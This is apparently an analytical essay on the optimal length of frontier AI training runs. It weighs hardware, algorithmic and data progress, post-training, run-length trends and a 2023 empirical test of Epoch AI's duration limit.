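| 1 year | 4,600 | 81% |
| 3 months | 22,000 | 95% |
| 1 month | 67,000 | 98% |
| 1 week | 300,000 | over 99% |

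Once a run is down to a few months, shortening it further adds little compute. Going from three months to one week yields about 5% more compute but requires almost 14 times as many chips, and a run spread over too many chips uses them less efficiently. However, improving algorithms strengthen the incentive to shorten the run. If their efficiency triples each year, a run that starts three months before the deadline uses algorithms 24% less efficient than those available at the deadline.

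Chip supply is another limit. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so the one-week run would need the equivalent of a fifth of it. Small renters can't count on finding spare chips either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU early in the year.

A developer that can resell its chips faces a similar incentive. If a chip loses value as fast as newer ones improve, its price falls by about 3% in a month. A developer could then buy $3 billion of chips, train for a month and resell them at a loss of about $100 million, ignoring interest and selling costs. This would require a market able to absorb billions of dollars of used chips at once.

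Rents also don't fall reliably. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a renter who waited between those dates would have got 28% less computing for the same money. Amazon's list price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The market seemed to be turning by the end of November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Whether a renter gains by waiting depends on how rents change over the next few months, and the long-run trend in price-performance is a poor guide to that.

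### What fits a frontier laboratory in 2026

Frontier laboratories rent much of their hardware, but seldom by the hour. SemiAnalysis found that these laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, often for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s or more. A laboratory with such a contract pays for the chips whether it trains on them or not, so for any one run it might as well own them.

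Laboratories and their suppliers also have to plan most of this capacity well before a particular run. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The timing of purchases still matters, but companies decide it for the whole fleet. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft had spread out its construction partly because he didn't want to "get stuck for four or five years of depreciation on one generation." This is the reasoning behind the wait calculation, applied to a series of data centres instead of a training run.

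A frontier laboratory in 2026 is therefore closest to a developer that already owns its cluster and can add chips to it as new sites open. It has little reason to delay a run to get a larger budget, so Epoch AI's decision to leave out g_I is sensible. The case for including g_H is weaker than Epoch AI suggests, because it applies to chips that a laboratory buys for a particular run but not to those it has already committed to for several years.

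The choice makes a fairly modest difference. With methods improving 3x a year, counting hardware at the 2026 rate shortens the optimal duration from 10.9 months to 8.0. Hardware contributes only 0.40 of the combined g of 1.50, and methods contribute the rest.

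## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of it a run misses

Researchers know the rate of algorithmic progress much less precisely than the rate of hardware progress. Central estimates for language models range from about 1.6x to 20x a year. If hardware improves 1.49x a year, the optimal duration is 14 months at the slower rate and 3.5 months at the faster one. Some of this spread is measurement error. The rest arises because researchers have measured different kinds of progress, only some of which a developer gains by waiting.

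### Estimates from published models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress compare models that developers have already released. The 44-fold gain that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, equivalent to 1.7x a year, comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), who tracked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Sevilla and colleagues called this rate the biggest uncertainty in their model because it came from image recognition and predated most research on how performance grows with compute. They suspected that some kinds of progress were faster.

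Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language model algorithms improve about 3x a year. Their statistical model treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. But some have better methods than others, and the more skilled ones tend to have larger budgets, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting bias could have distorted the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

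Individual tests also measure progress poorly over long periods, because new models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. To estimate how capability on this scale depends on compute, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a recipe but differ in size, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

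Among frontier models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. This result is very sensitive to the slope of 0.168, which was estimated from only 12 models. The first Llama family alone gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

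A more direct method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Scher (2025) did this and found a median improvement of 16x a year. After weighing other evidence, Scher's overall guess was 20x. Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress, which lists this result, shows how a single pair of models can distort the method's estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, a rate that would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

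The direct method also counts gains from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Many efficient models, such as DistilBERT, were trained this way, and the usual compute figures leave out the training of the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but a developer trying to build the best model in the world has no better model to learn from. Rates of 16x to 20x a year therefore probably fit a developer that is catching up better than one at the frontier.

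Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in the Epoch AI essay and estimated algorithmic progress at about 10x a year. Ho warned that this figure is a judgement and might change from one day to the next. The estimate covers all training, including post-training, which the other estimates capture only partly because developers publish so little about it.

Later estimates are mostly lower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and allowed each major developer its own level of efficiency. Improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5x a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. On difficult mathematics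 problems, the reduction was 11x, or about 4.4x a year.

Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as well as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. That gap equals about three years of shared progress, so a developer's choice of recipe can matter far more than a few months' delay.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x a year. That figure is mainly meant to describe the compute needed to run a finished model. Its main input is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the cost of running openly available models at a given benchmark score fell about 3x a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Progress in running models can differ a lot from progress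 in training them, because developers often train a small model for much longer than would be efficient so that the result is cheaper to run.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7x | none given | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, with later data) | Pre-training of language models |
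| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x (95%, across Llama families) | Frontier models on combined benchmarks |
| Scher, 2025 | 16x to 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | Least compute needed for a fixed capability |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | Judgement covering all training |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 3.5x | none given | Gains shared by all developers |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x | Mainly the cost of running models |

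The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year for algorithmic improvement, but that range comes from research published in 2024, so it is not new evidence.

### Gains that appear only at scale

These estimates show how much progress occurred but not which improvements caused it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the causes by training small models with and without particular improvements. When they replaced four modern components of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with older versions, efficiency fell by only a quarter, a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the effects of the components measured one at a time predicts a factor of 3.43.

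The switch to the Transformer itself had a much larger effect, which grew with the size of the run. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an earlier type of network, in runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at around 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to runs of about 10²³ FLOP and estimated a gain of 846x. They attributed nearly another 10x to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 91% of the progress up to 2025 that the researchers could explain.

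Their total for 2012 to 2023 is 6,930x, or 2.23x a year. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found 22,000x for the same period. The two methods agree fairly well on the total but have very different implications for a developer deciding whether to wait.

Suppose developers adopted the Transformer in 2018, invented nothing afterwards and kept increasing their compute. Each larger run would widen the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, so a researcher comparing new models with old ones would record steady algorithmic progress. But a developer who waited a year with the same budget would gain nothing, because the recipe wouldn't have changed. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example of how much the baseline matters. They consider a modern Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, its efficiency improves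 by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a standard Transformer.

The wait calculation should use the best recipe available today as its baseline. Against that baseline, 2.23x a year could be much too high an estimate of the gain from changes to the network and the training procedure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, puts the gain from such changes since 2018 at less than 10x in total, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer and the 2022 correction. If nothing else in the recipe improved, the optimal duration would be 18 months on newly bought chips and nearly four years on a cluster the developer already owns.

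That is probably too pessimistic. The experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for frontier models are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better data or post-training. As Epoch AI points out, models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scaling up old inventions.

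### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If methods had improved 10x a year, the later model would have been about a million times as efficient, and changes to the design can't plausibly account for that. Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better training data explains most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Early developers trained on lightly filtered web pages. Later developers filter text heavily, generate some of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to perform. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data.

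*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study on Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested this idea. The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Both changes together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year.

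The researchers gave several reasons why a frontier run might see faster progress. Some improvements to the model pay off only at a larger scale, and others keep very large runs from breaking down, which doesn't show up as efficiency in a small test. Their experiment also left out synthetic text and material written by paid experts. But careful filtering may help large models less, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest models in the experiment.

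A cost comparison gives a similar result. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. For $73, nanochat, a small open project, now trains a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from faster code and 8x from better data. Leaving out hardware, the gain is 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year. The individual factors are guesses, but they are consistent with data contributing the most.

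The same essay points out that a calculation that adds hardware and algorithmic progress together can count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer's code uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. The developer buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the code, which brings utilization back to 60% and makes the code 1.5 times as fast. Hardware estimates based on peak speed already include that gain in g_H, so counting it again in g_S makes the calculated optimal duration too short.

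### What a run can adopt after it starts

Even a correct estimate of g_S may overstate the case for waiting, because a run can adopt some improvements that appear after it starts. But the network's design and size are largely fixed. For example, a developer who started a two-year run in 2021 would probably have chosen too large a model by the standards of the 2022 correction. The developer could have trained it on more data, but couldn't have shrunk it without starting again or performing the kind of surgery OpenAI used on its Dota 2 system.

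Post-training is the clearest exception, because a developer chooses these methods when pre-training is nearly over and can use the latest ones even if the run started early. Epoch AI's essay cites estimates that individual post-training techniques usually improve performance as much as increasing training compute by 5x to 30x, and that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10x more compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

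Engineers can also switch to faster code partway through a run, when they restart it from a saved checkpoint. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute the Transformer's attention operation, made some training setups about three times as fast without changing what the model computes. New data added partway through a run provides only part of its benefit, because it helps only the remaining steps.

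To include this in the calculation, let f be the share of g_S that is locked in at the start. Locked-in methods improve at a rate of f × g_S while the developer waits. The other improvements will be available by the deadline whether the run starts early or late, so they multiply every option equally and drop out. The optimal duration becomes

L = 1 / (g_H + f × g_S)

If algorithms improve 10x a year and hardware improves 1.49x, the optimal run length L is 4.4 months when a run misses all the algorithmic progress made after it starts (f = 1) and 7.7 months when it misses half (f = 0.5).

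The right value of f depends on the estimate of g_S. The 3x figure from 2024 covers only pre-training, so most of it is probably locked in. Anson Ho's 10x also includes post-training, much of which a developer can add later. If pre-training methods improve 3x a year and post-training methods improve another 3x, which is Anthropic's informal estimate, total progress is 9x a year. Half of that, on a logarithmic scale, is locked in, so f = 0.5. The optimal duration is then 8.0 months, the same as with 3x and f = 1. Much of the apparent disagreement between 3x and 10x therefore doesn't affect the optimal duration, but using 10x with f = 1 would make the run much too short.

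This separation is less clear when post-training is itself a long reinforcement-learning run. The developer then fixes some methods when that stage begins and misses any improvements to them that appear before it ends. But reinforcement learning starts after pre-training, so the developer misses less than if they had fixed every method on the first day.

The formula is also too generous to improvements that help only the remaining steps. It treats them as if they improved the whole run, which is accurate for post-training but not for new data or faster code. Suppose methods improve 3x a year and the developer can adopt every improvement immediately, but only for the steps still to come. With f = 0, the formula gives 2.5 years, the same as for hardware alone. Working out the compute step by step gives

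L = ln(1 + g_S / g_H) / g_S

which is about 14 months. The steps at the beginning of the run use the worst methods, so the developer loses relatively little by skipping them to get better chips. In this case, being able to change methods at any time has the same effect as setting f to about 0.4.

### The optimal duration at each rate

Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 inputs give an optimal run length of 1.2 years when hardware and algorithms are both improving, or 6.5 months if waiting also brings a larger budget. The wide confidence interval around Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 8.6 months mostly reflects uncertainty about algorithmic progress. The estimate falls from 12.1 months to 5.7 as the assumed rate of algorithmic progress rises from 2x to 6x a year, but it varies only between 8.1 and 9.1 months across the range of hardware rates.

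The table uses the 2026 hardware rate of 1.49x a year. All durations are in months.

| Algorithmic progress per year | New chips, everything locked in | New chips, half locked in | Owned cluster, everything locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 18.1 | 22.6 | 45.7 |
| 2x | 11.0 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| 3x | 8.0 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 6x | 5.5 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| 10x | 4.4 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| 20x | 3.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 50x | 2.8 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

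For a frontier laboratory, locked-in progress of 2x to 6x a year seems the most defensible range. The higher estimates include distillation or post-training, while the lower ones come from small experiments or leave out data. With this range, the optimal training run lasts 5.5 to 11 months on new chips and about 7 to 17 months on an owned cluster.

Because L depends on the logarithm of the yearly rate, large errors in the rate cause smaller errors in the duration. A developer who plans for 3x a year when the true rate is 10x will train for 8.0 months instead of 4.4 and still get 81% of the maximum effective compute. One who plans for 10x when the true rate is 3x will get 87%. When the rate is this uncertain, a shorter run is therefore slightly safer.

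### Adding chips to a run with a fixed recipe

The table assumes that the amount of hardware stays the same throughout the run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which the developer keeps buying chips as its budget grows but can't change its methods. In that case, budget growth no longer cancels out.

Let M be the run's total compute, measured as the number of years the starting chips would need to do the same work. The condition for the best starting date, rearranged from the published formula, is

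g_S × M + g_H × L = 1

where, writing G for g_H + g_I,

M = L + g_I × (e^(G × L) − 1 − G × L) / G²

The 1 on the right represents the day's work from the starting chips that a run loses by starting a day later. In return, those chips are better value (the g_H term) and better methods make all the run's compute more effective (the g_S term). If the developer adds no chips during the run, M equals L and the condition reduces to L = 1/(g_H + g_S). If it does add chips, M is larger than L. The better methods then apply to more computing for the same lost day, so the best run starts later and is shorter.

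On the 2022 inputs, the optimal duration is 10.2 months. In that time, the growing cluster does as much work as the starting chips would do in 16.9 months, so the chips added later supply about 40% of the compute. With M = 1.41 years and L = 0.85 years, the two terms are 0.54 × 1.41 = 0.76 and 0.28 × 0.85 = 0.24, which sum to 1. This duration is shorter than the 1.2 years for a fixed budget because much of the computing happens late and would benefit from a newer recipe. It is longer than the 6.5 months for a developer that can't add chips because a developer that can add them doesn't have to delay the whole run to spend its future budget.

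Current rates shorten the optimal run further. If the computing speed of a frontier run grows 3.6x a year, and hardware contributes 1.49x of that, the formula gives 6.5 months when algorithms improve 3x a year and 3.9 months when they improve 10x. If a laboratory's own cluster grows that fast regardless of what it decides about the run, the hardware incentive to shorten the run disappears, and the optimal durations are 7.3 and 4.1 months. These figures assume that every new chip joins the run. Laboratories also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so the real effect is probably smaller.

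The table in *The longest training run* is the best source for its results, because parts of the surrounding text are out of date. The opening summary still gives a limit of 3 months for developers that can't upgrade their hardware, and the conclusion gives 2.5 months as the bottom of the overall range. Sevilla and colleagues corrected an error in that calculation in June 2023, and the shortest duration in the table is now 6.5 months. The summary also gives a limit of 1.2 years for developers that can upgrade, but the case added in 2026 gives 10.2 months. The headline figure of 14 to 15 months is the same 1.2 years, which applies to a fixed budget and the 2022 rates of progress.

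## How long frontier training runs have been

Frontier training runs have mostly been shorter than the optimal durations calculated so far, but they have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. If that continues, runs will reach Epoch AI's estimated limit of 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

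### The trend and the crossover date

Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it was one of the five largest by training compute when it came out. Thirty-eight models released after 2020 met that condition and had an estimated training time. Epoch AI fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, which assumes that training time grows at a constant percentage rate. It then repeated the fit on random resamples of the models, paired each fit with a randomly drawn value of the limit, and calculated when training time would reach that limit.

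If the length of training runs grows 1.4x a year, working back from May 2027 gives a typical duration of about 2 months for a frontier model published in March 2023, 3 months for one published in spring 2024, and 7.5 months for one published in December 2026.

Much of the uncertainty about the crossover comes from the limit. Even if durations grew at exactly 1.4x a year, Epoch AI's range for the limit (6.1 to 14.2 months) would put the crossover anywhere from about May 2026 to November 2028. The rates in the previous section widen that range. If algorithms improve 6x a year and a developer buys new chips, the limit is 5.5 months, and the trend passed it around January 2026. If algorithms improve 2x a year and the developer already owns its cluster, the limit is 17 months, and the crossover is in 2029.

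The dates are also publication dates. Epoch AI has noted that models are often announced weeks or months after training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. A constant lag doesn't affect the growth rate, but it means runs would reach the limit some months before the resulting models appear.

### Runs from 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence on whether the trend has continued. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies were most secretive about. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied some of the same criteria to 41 releases of openly available models, and only two met the criterion for disclosing how long development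 took. The sample left out closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude, whose developers publish even less about training.

The table lists some of the durations that are available.

| Model | Released | Time in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 90–100 days | Leaked data |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | up to 90 days | Epoch AI's figure |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2025 | 56 days | Technical report |
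| EngGPT2 | 2026 | about 41 days | Technical report |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 6 months of pre-training | Outside estimate |

The GPT-4 figure comes from data that SemiAnalysis obtained and Transformer reported. According to the same data, the run used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. GPT-4 took longer to train than the trend implies for its date, while Llama 3's training time was close to the trend.

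The two technical reports are more reliable, but their models are far from the frontier. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model with 32 billion weights, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly 500 times as much. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that used about 1/9,000 of Grok 4's compute. Developers can finish runs of this scale in a few weeks on a modest cluster, so these runs provide almost no evidence about how long the largest ones take.

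The only estimate for a frontier model from 2026 comes from an outsider. Thompson (2026), in *GPT-6*, dates the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra from about January to July 2026. Six months would be close to the trend, which gives about seven for a model published that September. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed these dates, and there are reasons to doubt them. In March, Sam Altman said OpenAI was using its site in Abilene, Texas, to train what would hopefully be the best model in the world. Thompson takes this to mean GPT-6, but the remark fits GPT-5.5, which came out six weeks later, at least as well. By the end of July, OpenAI was also demonstrating Astra to officials in Washington and had already used an internal version to solve research problems in mathematics. If pre-training had ended only that month, OpenAI would have had very little time for reinforcement learning before doing either.

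Large clusters have also made long runs less necessary. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic used at most 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models. At the same efficiency, the whole site could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week and match Grok 4 in about a month. Real runs take longer because laboratories seldom give one run a whole site and because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Still, a laboratory with access to a site like this would not need to train for several months, though it could choose to.

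The trend may have held through 2026, but the only frontier figure supporting it is an unconfirmed estimate. The projected crossover is still extrapolated from models published by 2025.

### Where a run ends

Reinforcement learning after pre-training makes a run's duration harder to define. In *Olmo 3*, for example, pre-training took about 47 days, including two short stages at the end. Further training to teach the model to reason brought the elapsed time to 56 days. The team released that model and then continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. The run lasted 47, 56 or 77 days, depending on which stages count.

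Those last 21 days added more than a third to the calendar time but only about 11% to the chip-hours, because they used 224 chips, while pre-training had used up to 1,024. Similarly, the main pre-training stage in *EngGPT2* used 93% of the chip-hours but lasted only 23 of the 41 days. Counting post-training can make a run's duration much longer, even if it adds little compute.

Reinforcement learning can also stop and restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning of its latest models while engineers secured the training systems. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the statement in August. A pause adds wall-clock time without adding compute. The new monitoring also adds some time, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to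 the computing required for the work it monitors.

Frequent releases can come from long training runs. OpenAI released six numbered models between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 thirteen months later. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described one of them, GPT-5.5, as "a new pre-train", which implies that at least some of the others were made by further training an existing model. The weights behind such a series could have been trained on and off for more than a year, although no single stage lasted that long.

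Whether reported durations include post-training affects the trend. Epoch AI estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so the older durations are essentially pre-training times. If newer figures include months of reinforcement learning, durations will seem to grow faster than before. If they leave it out, growth in the total time may go unnoticed.

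### A test of how developers decide

Even if runs stay below the limit, developers may not be choosing their length for the reason the theory gives. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023) tested this. It came out of a mentorship programme in which researchers from Epoch AI, which had proposed the theory, supervised students from the Harvard AI Safety Team. The project started with 746 training runs from Epoch AI's databases and kept 95, dropping the others mostly because they had no recorded length.

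The longest of the 95 training runs was from 2019 and lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. The project compared it with four versions of the limit, using Epoch AI's estimates of growth rates at the time.

| What improves while the developer waits | Limit (months) | Longest run within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 42.6 | Yes |
| Hardware and algorithms | 9.96 | Yes |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.12 | Yes |
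| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | 5.4 | No |

A run can exceed the shortest limit without contradicting the calculation, which implies only that longer runs waste effective compute. A six-month run with an optimum of 5.4 months wastes less than 1%. The project's conclusion that the data had falsified the limit is therefore too strong.

The three limits that passed are also weak evidence. Any run of ordinary length falls well within the 42.6-month limit, and a limit near ten months is a real test only if some developers are tempted to train for that long. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, trained for ten months ending in April 2019, longer than two of the limits that passed. Either the dataset left it out or it counted the time differently. But OpenAI Five's researchers could adopt new methods during training, so it isn't a clear counterexample.

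The project then looked for the theory's trade-off between training longer and waiting for better chips. If developers made this trade-off, shorter runs should have used hardware with better price-performance than longer runs from the same year. The project found no such relationship in any year except 2016, for which it had only four runs. The average run used a type of GPU that was 2.54 years old, and so got about half as much computing per dollar as the best available chips offered.

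If a developer already owns its chips, their age matters less to the calculation, because the optimal duration then depends only on progress in algorithms. The 2023 project valued every chip at its full purchase price, as if the developer had bought it for that run and would never use it again. Its finding is therefore evidence against the version of the theory that assumes developers buy chips for each run, but not against the version that assumes they use an existing cluster. Frontier developers do train on older chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, which had been released about two years before training finished.

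The project also found that longer runs delivered more FLOP per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer. But it calculated FLOP per dollar by multiplying a chip's speed per dollar by the length of the run. Run lengths varied by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation between length and FLOP per dollar was almost inevitable, as the project partly acknowledged. The correlation also doesn't account for the better methods developers could use by starting later.

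The project emailed many AI researchers to ask how developers decide how long to train. Most didn't answer or said they couldn't discuss it. The most useful replies came from the online community of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. They said that hardware improves in large, unpredictable jumps and that researchers don't plan their runs around it. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. This claim is second-hand, but if it is true, OpenAI switched to better hardware during the run without having planned for it.

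The project concluded that the limit is plausible but that the theory is wrong about how developers choose the length of a run. It was more than 95% confident that the theory didn't describe past decisions and 85% confident that it wouldn't describe future ones. It instead suggested six months as a rough maximum for runs before 2030, only because no run in its data had been longer. Extending the trend in each year's longest run gave a maximum of 6.6 months for 2030.

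An Epoch AI researcher later conceded much of this in the comments. As the researcher understood it, developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. But the researcher defended the limit, and expected a maximum of about a year to hold roughly as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. The researcher also cited newer data showing that run lengths across notable models had grown about 30% a year over a decade. At that rate, runs of up to 90 days would grow to nine months by the end of the decade, longer than the project's extrapolation.

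The two sides hardly disagree about how developers behave, and the limit on run length doesn't depend on it, because a later, shorter run beats an overlong one regardless of the developer's reasoning. There is good evidence that ordinary researchers don't calculate whether to wait before starting a run, but it is still unknown whether OpenAI or Google does. The project's data can't settle that. Even its separate check of the largest runs included everything above 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200,000 of GPT-4's compute. Its price comparisons also left out every run on Google's own chips, because Google rents them out but doesn't sell them, so some of the largest runs of the period were missing.

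### How much a three-month run loses

Developers can ignore the calculation because the loss from choosing the wrong run length is fairly easy to make up. If the optimal length is 8.6 months, a three-month run ending on the same date reaches 67% of the maximum effective compute. A developer could make up the difference by using 49% more chips or by finishing about three and a half months later. Frontier training compute has been growing 5x a year, so a 49% increase is about three months of normal growth.

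How much a three-month run loses depends on the optimal length. If the optimum is 5.5 months, the three-month run reaches 86% of the maximum. If it is 10.9 months, as for an owned cluster with methods improving 3x a year, the three-month run reaches only 57%. But it would also use only 28% of the chip-time of the optimal run, leaving the cluster free for almost eight months of other work. An owner that wants to run experiments or serve paying customers may prefer the shorter run.

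Lengthening runs brings little benefit as they approach the limit. On Epoch AI's trend, durations would rise from 6.1 months in May 2026 to 8.6 in May 2027. For a developer with a fixed budget and deadline, that 40% increase in training time brings only 5% more effective compute, because the longer run has to start with older chips and methods. Going past the limit also does little harm at first. If the trend continued for another year, to 12 months, runs would lose about 6% of the maximum effective compute. A year after that, at 17 months, they would lose 25%. Growth in run lengths is therefore more likely to fade over several years than to stop suddenly at the crossover date, and commercial pressure could end it before 2027.

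### If runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, but growth could slow by less than that share suggests when runs stop getting longer. In Epoch AI's more recent figures, total compute has grown 5x a year since 2020 and the computing speed used for each run has grown about 3.6x a year, so longer runs accounted for only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. At these rates, compute would grow 46-fold in three years if runs stayed the same length, instead of 125-fold.

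Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a slightly lower figure than 3.6x, based on a separate calculation. For 19 frontier models with known training durations, it calculates how much compute each model's hardware could have delivered in one year. That amount grew 3.2x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.3x to 4.3x, while actual training compute grew 4.8x a year. The analysis assumes a one-year limit on training runs, which they would reach around 2029.

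Developers would have to increase the computing speed behind each run 5x a year to keep compute growing at that rate without longer runs. They can build larger data centres or connect several, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their spending would support rapid expansion for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

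The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024. Frontier runs can outgrow supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories still use a minority of the world's AI compute, so they could do this for a few years. After that, the growth of frontier runs would depend on total chip production, which would be difficult to speed up when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

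Laboratories could also move chips from experiments to final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
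| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, rely on spending that the companies disclosed when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's estimated FLOP into dollars, using assumed rental prices and chip efficiencies. One video model, whose cost could be from $5 million to $51 million, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but in all three cases most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

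A laboratory could double the size of its final runs without buying more chips by raising their share of research compute from 10% to 20%. That would replace about two years of growth in run lengths at 1.4x a year. But it could do this only a few times, and it would have less compute for experiments, which would probably slow progress in methods. A large run also takes up a much larger share of a laboratory's capacity while it is under way than of its yearly spending. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, and called this "pretty irresponsible". Spreading the same work over nine months would have needed only a third as many chips at a time, an advantage of long runs that the wait calculation leaves out.

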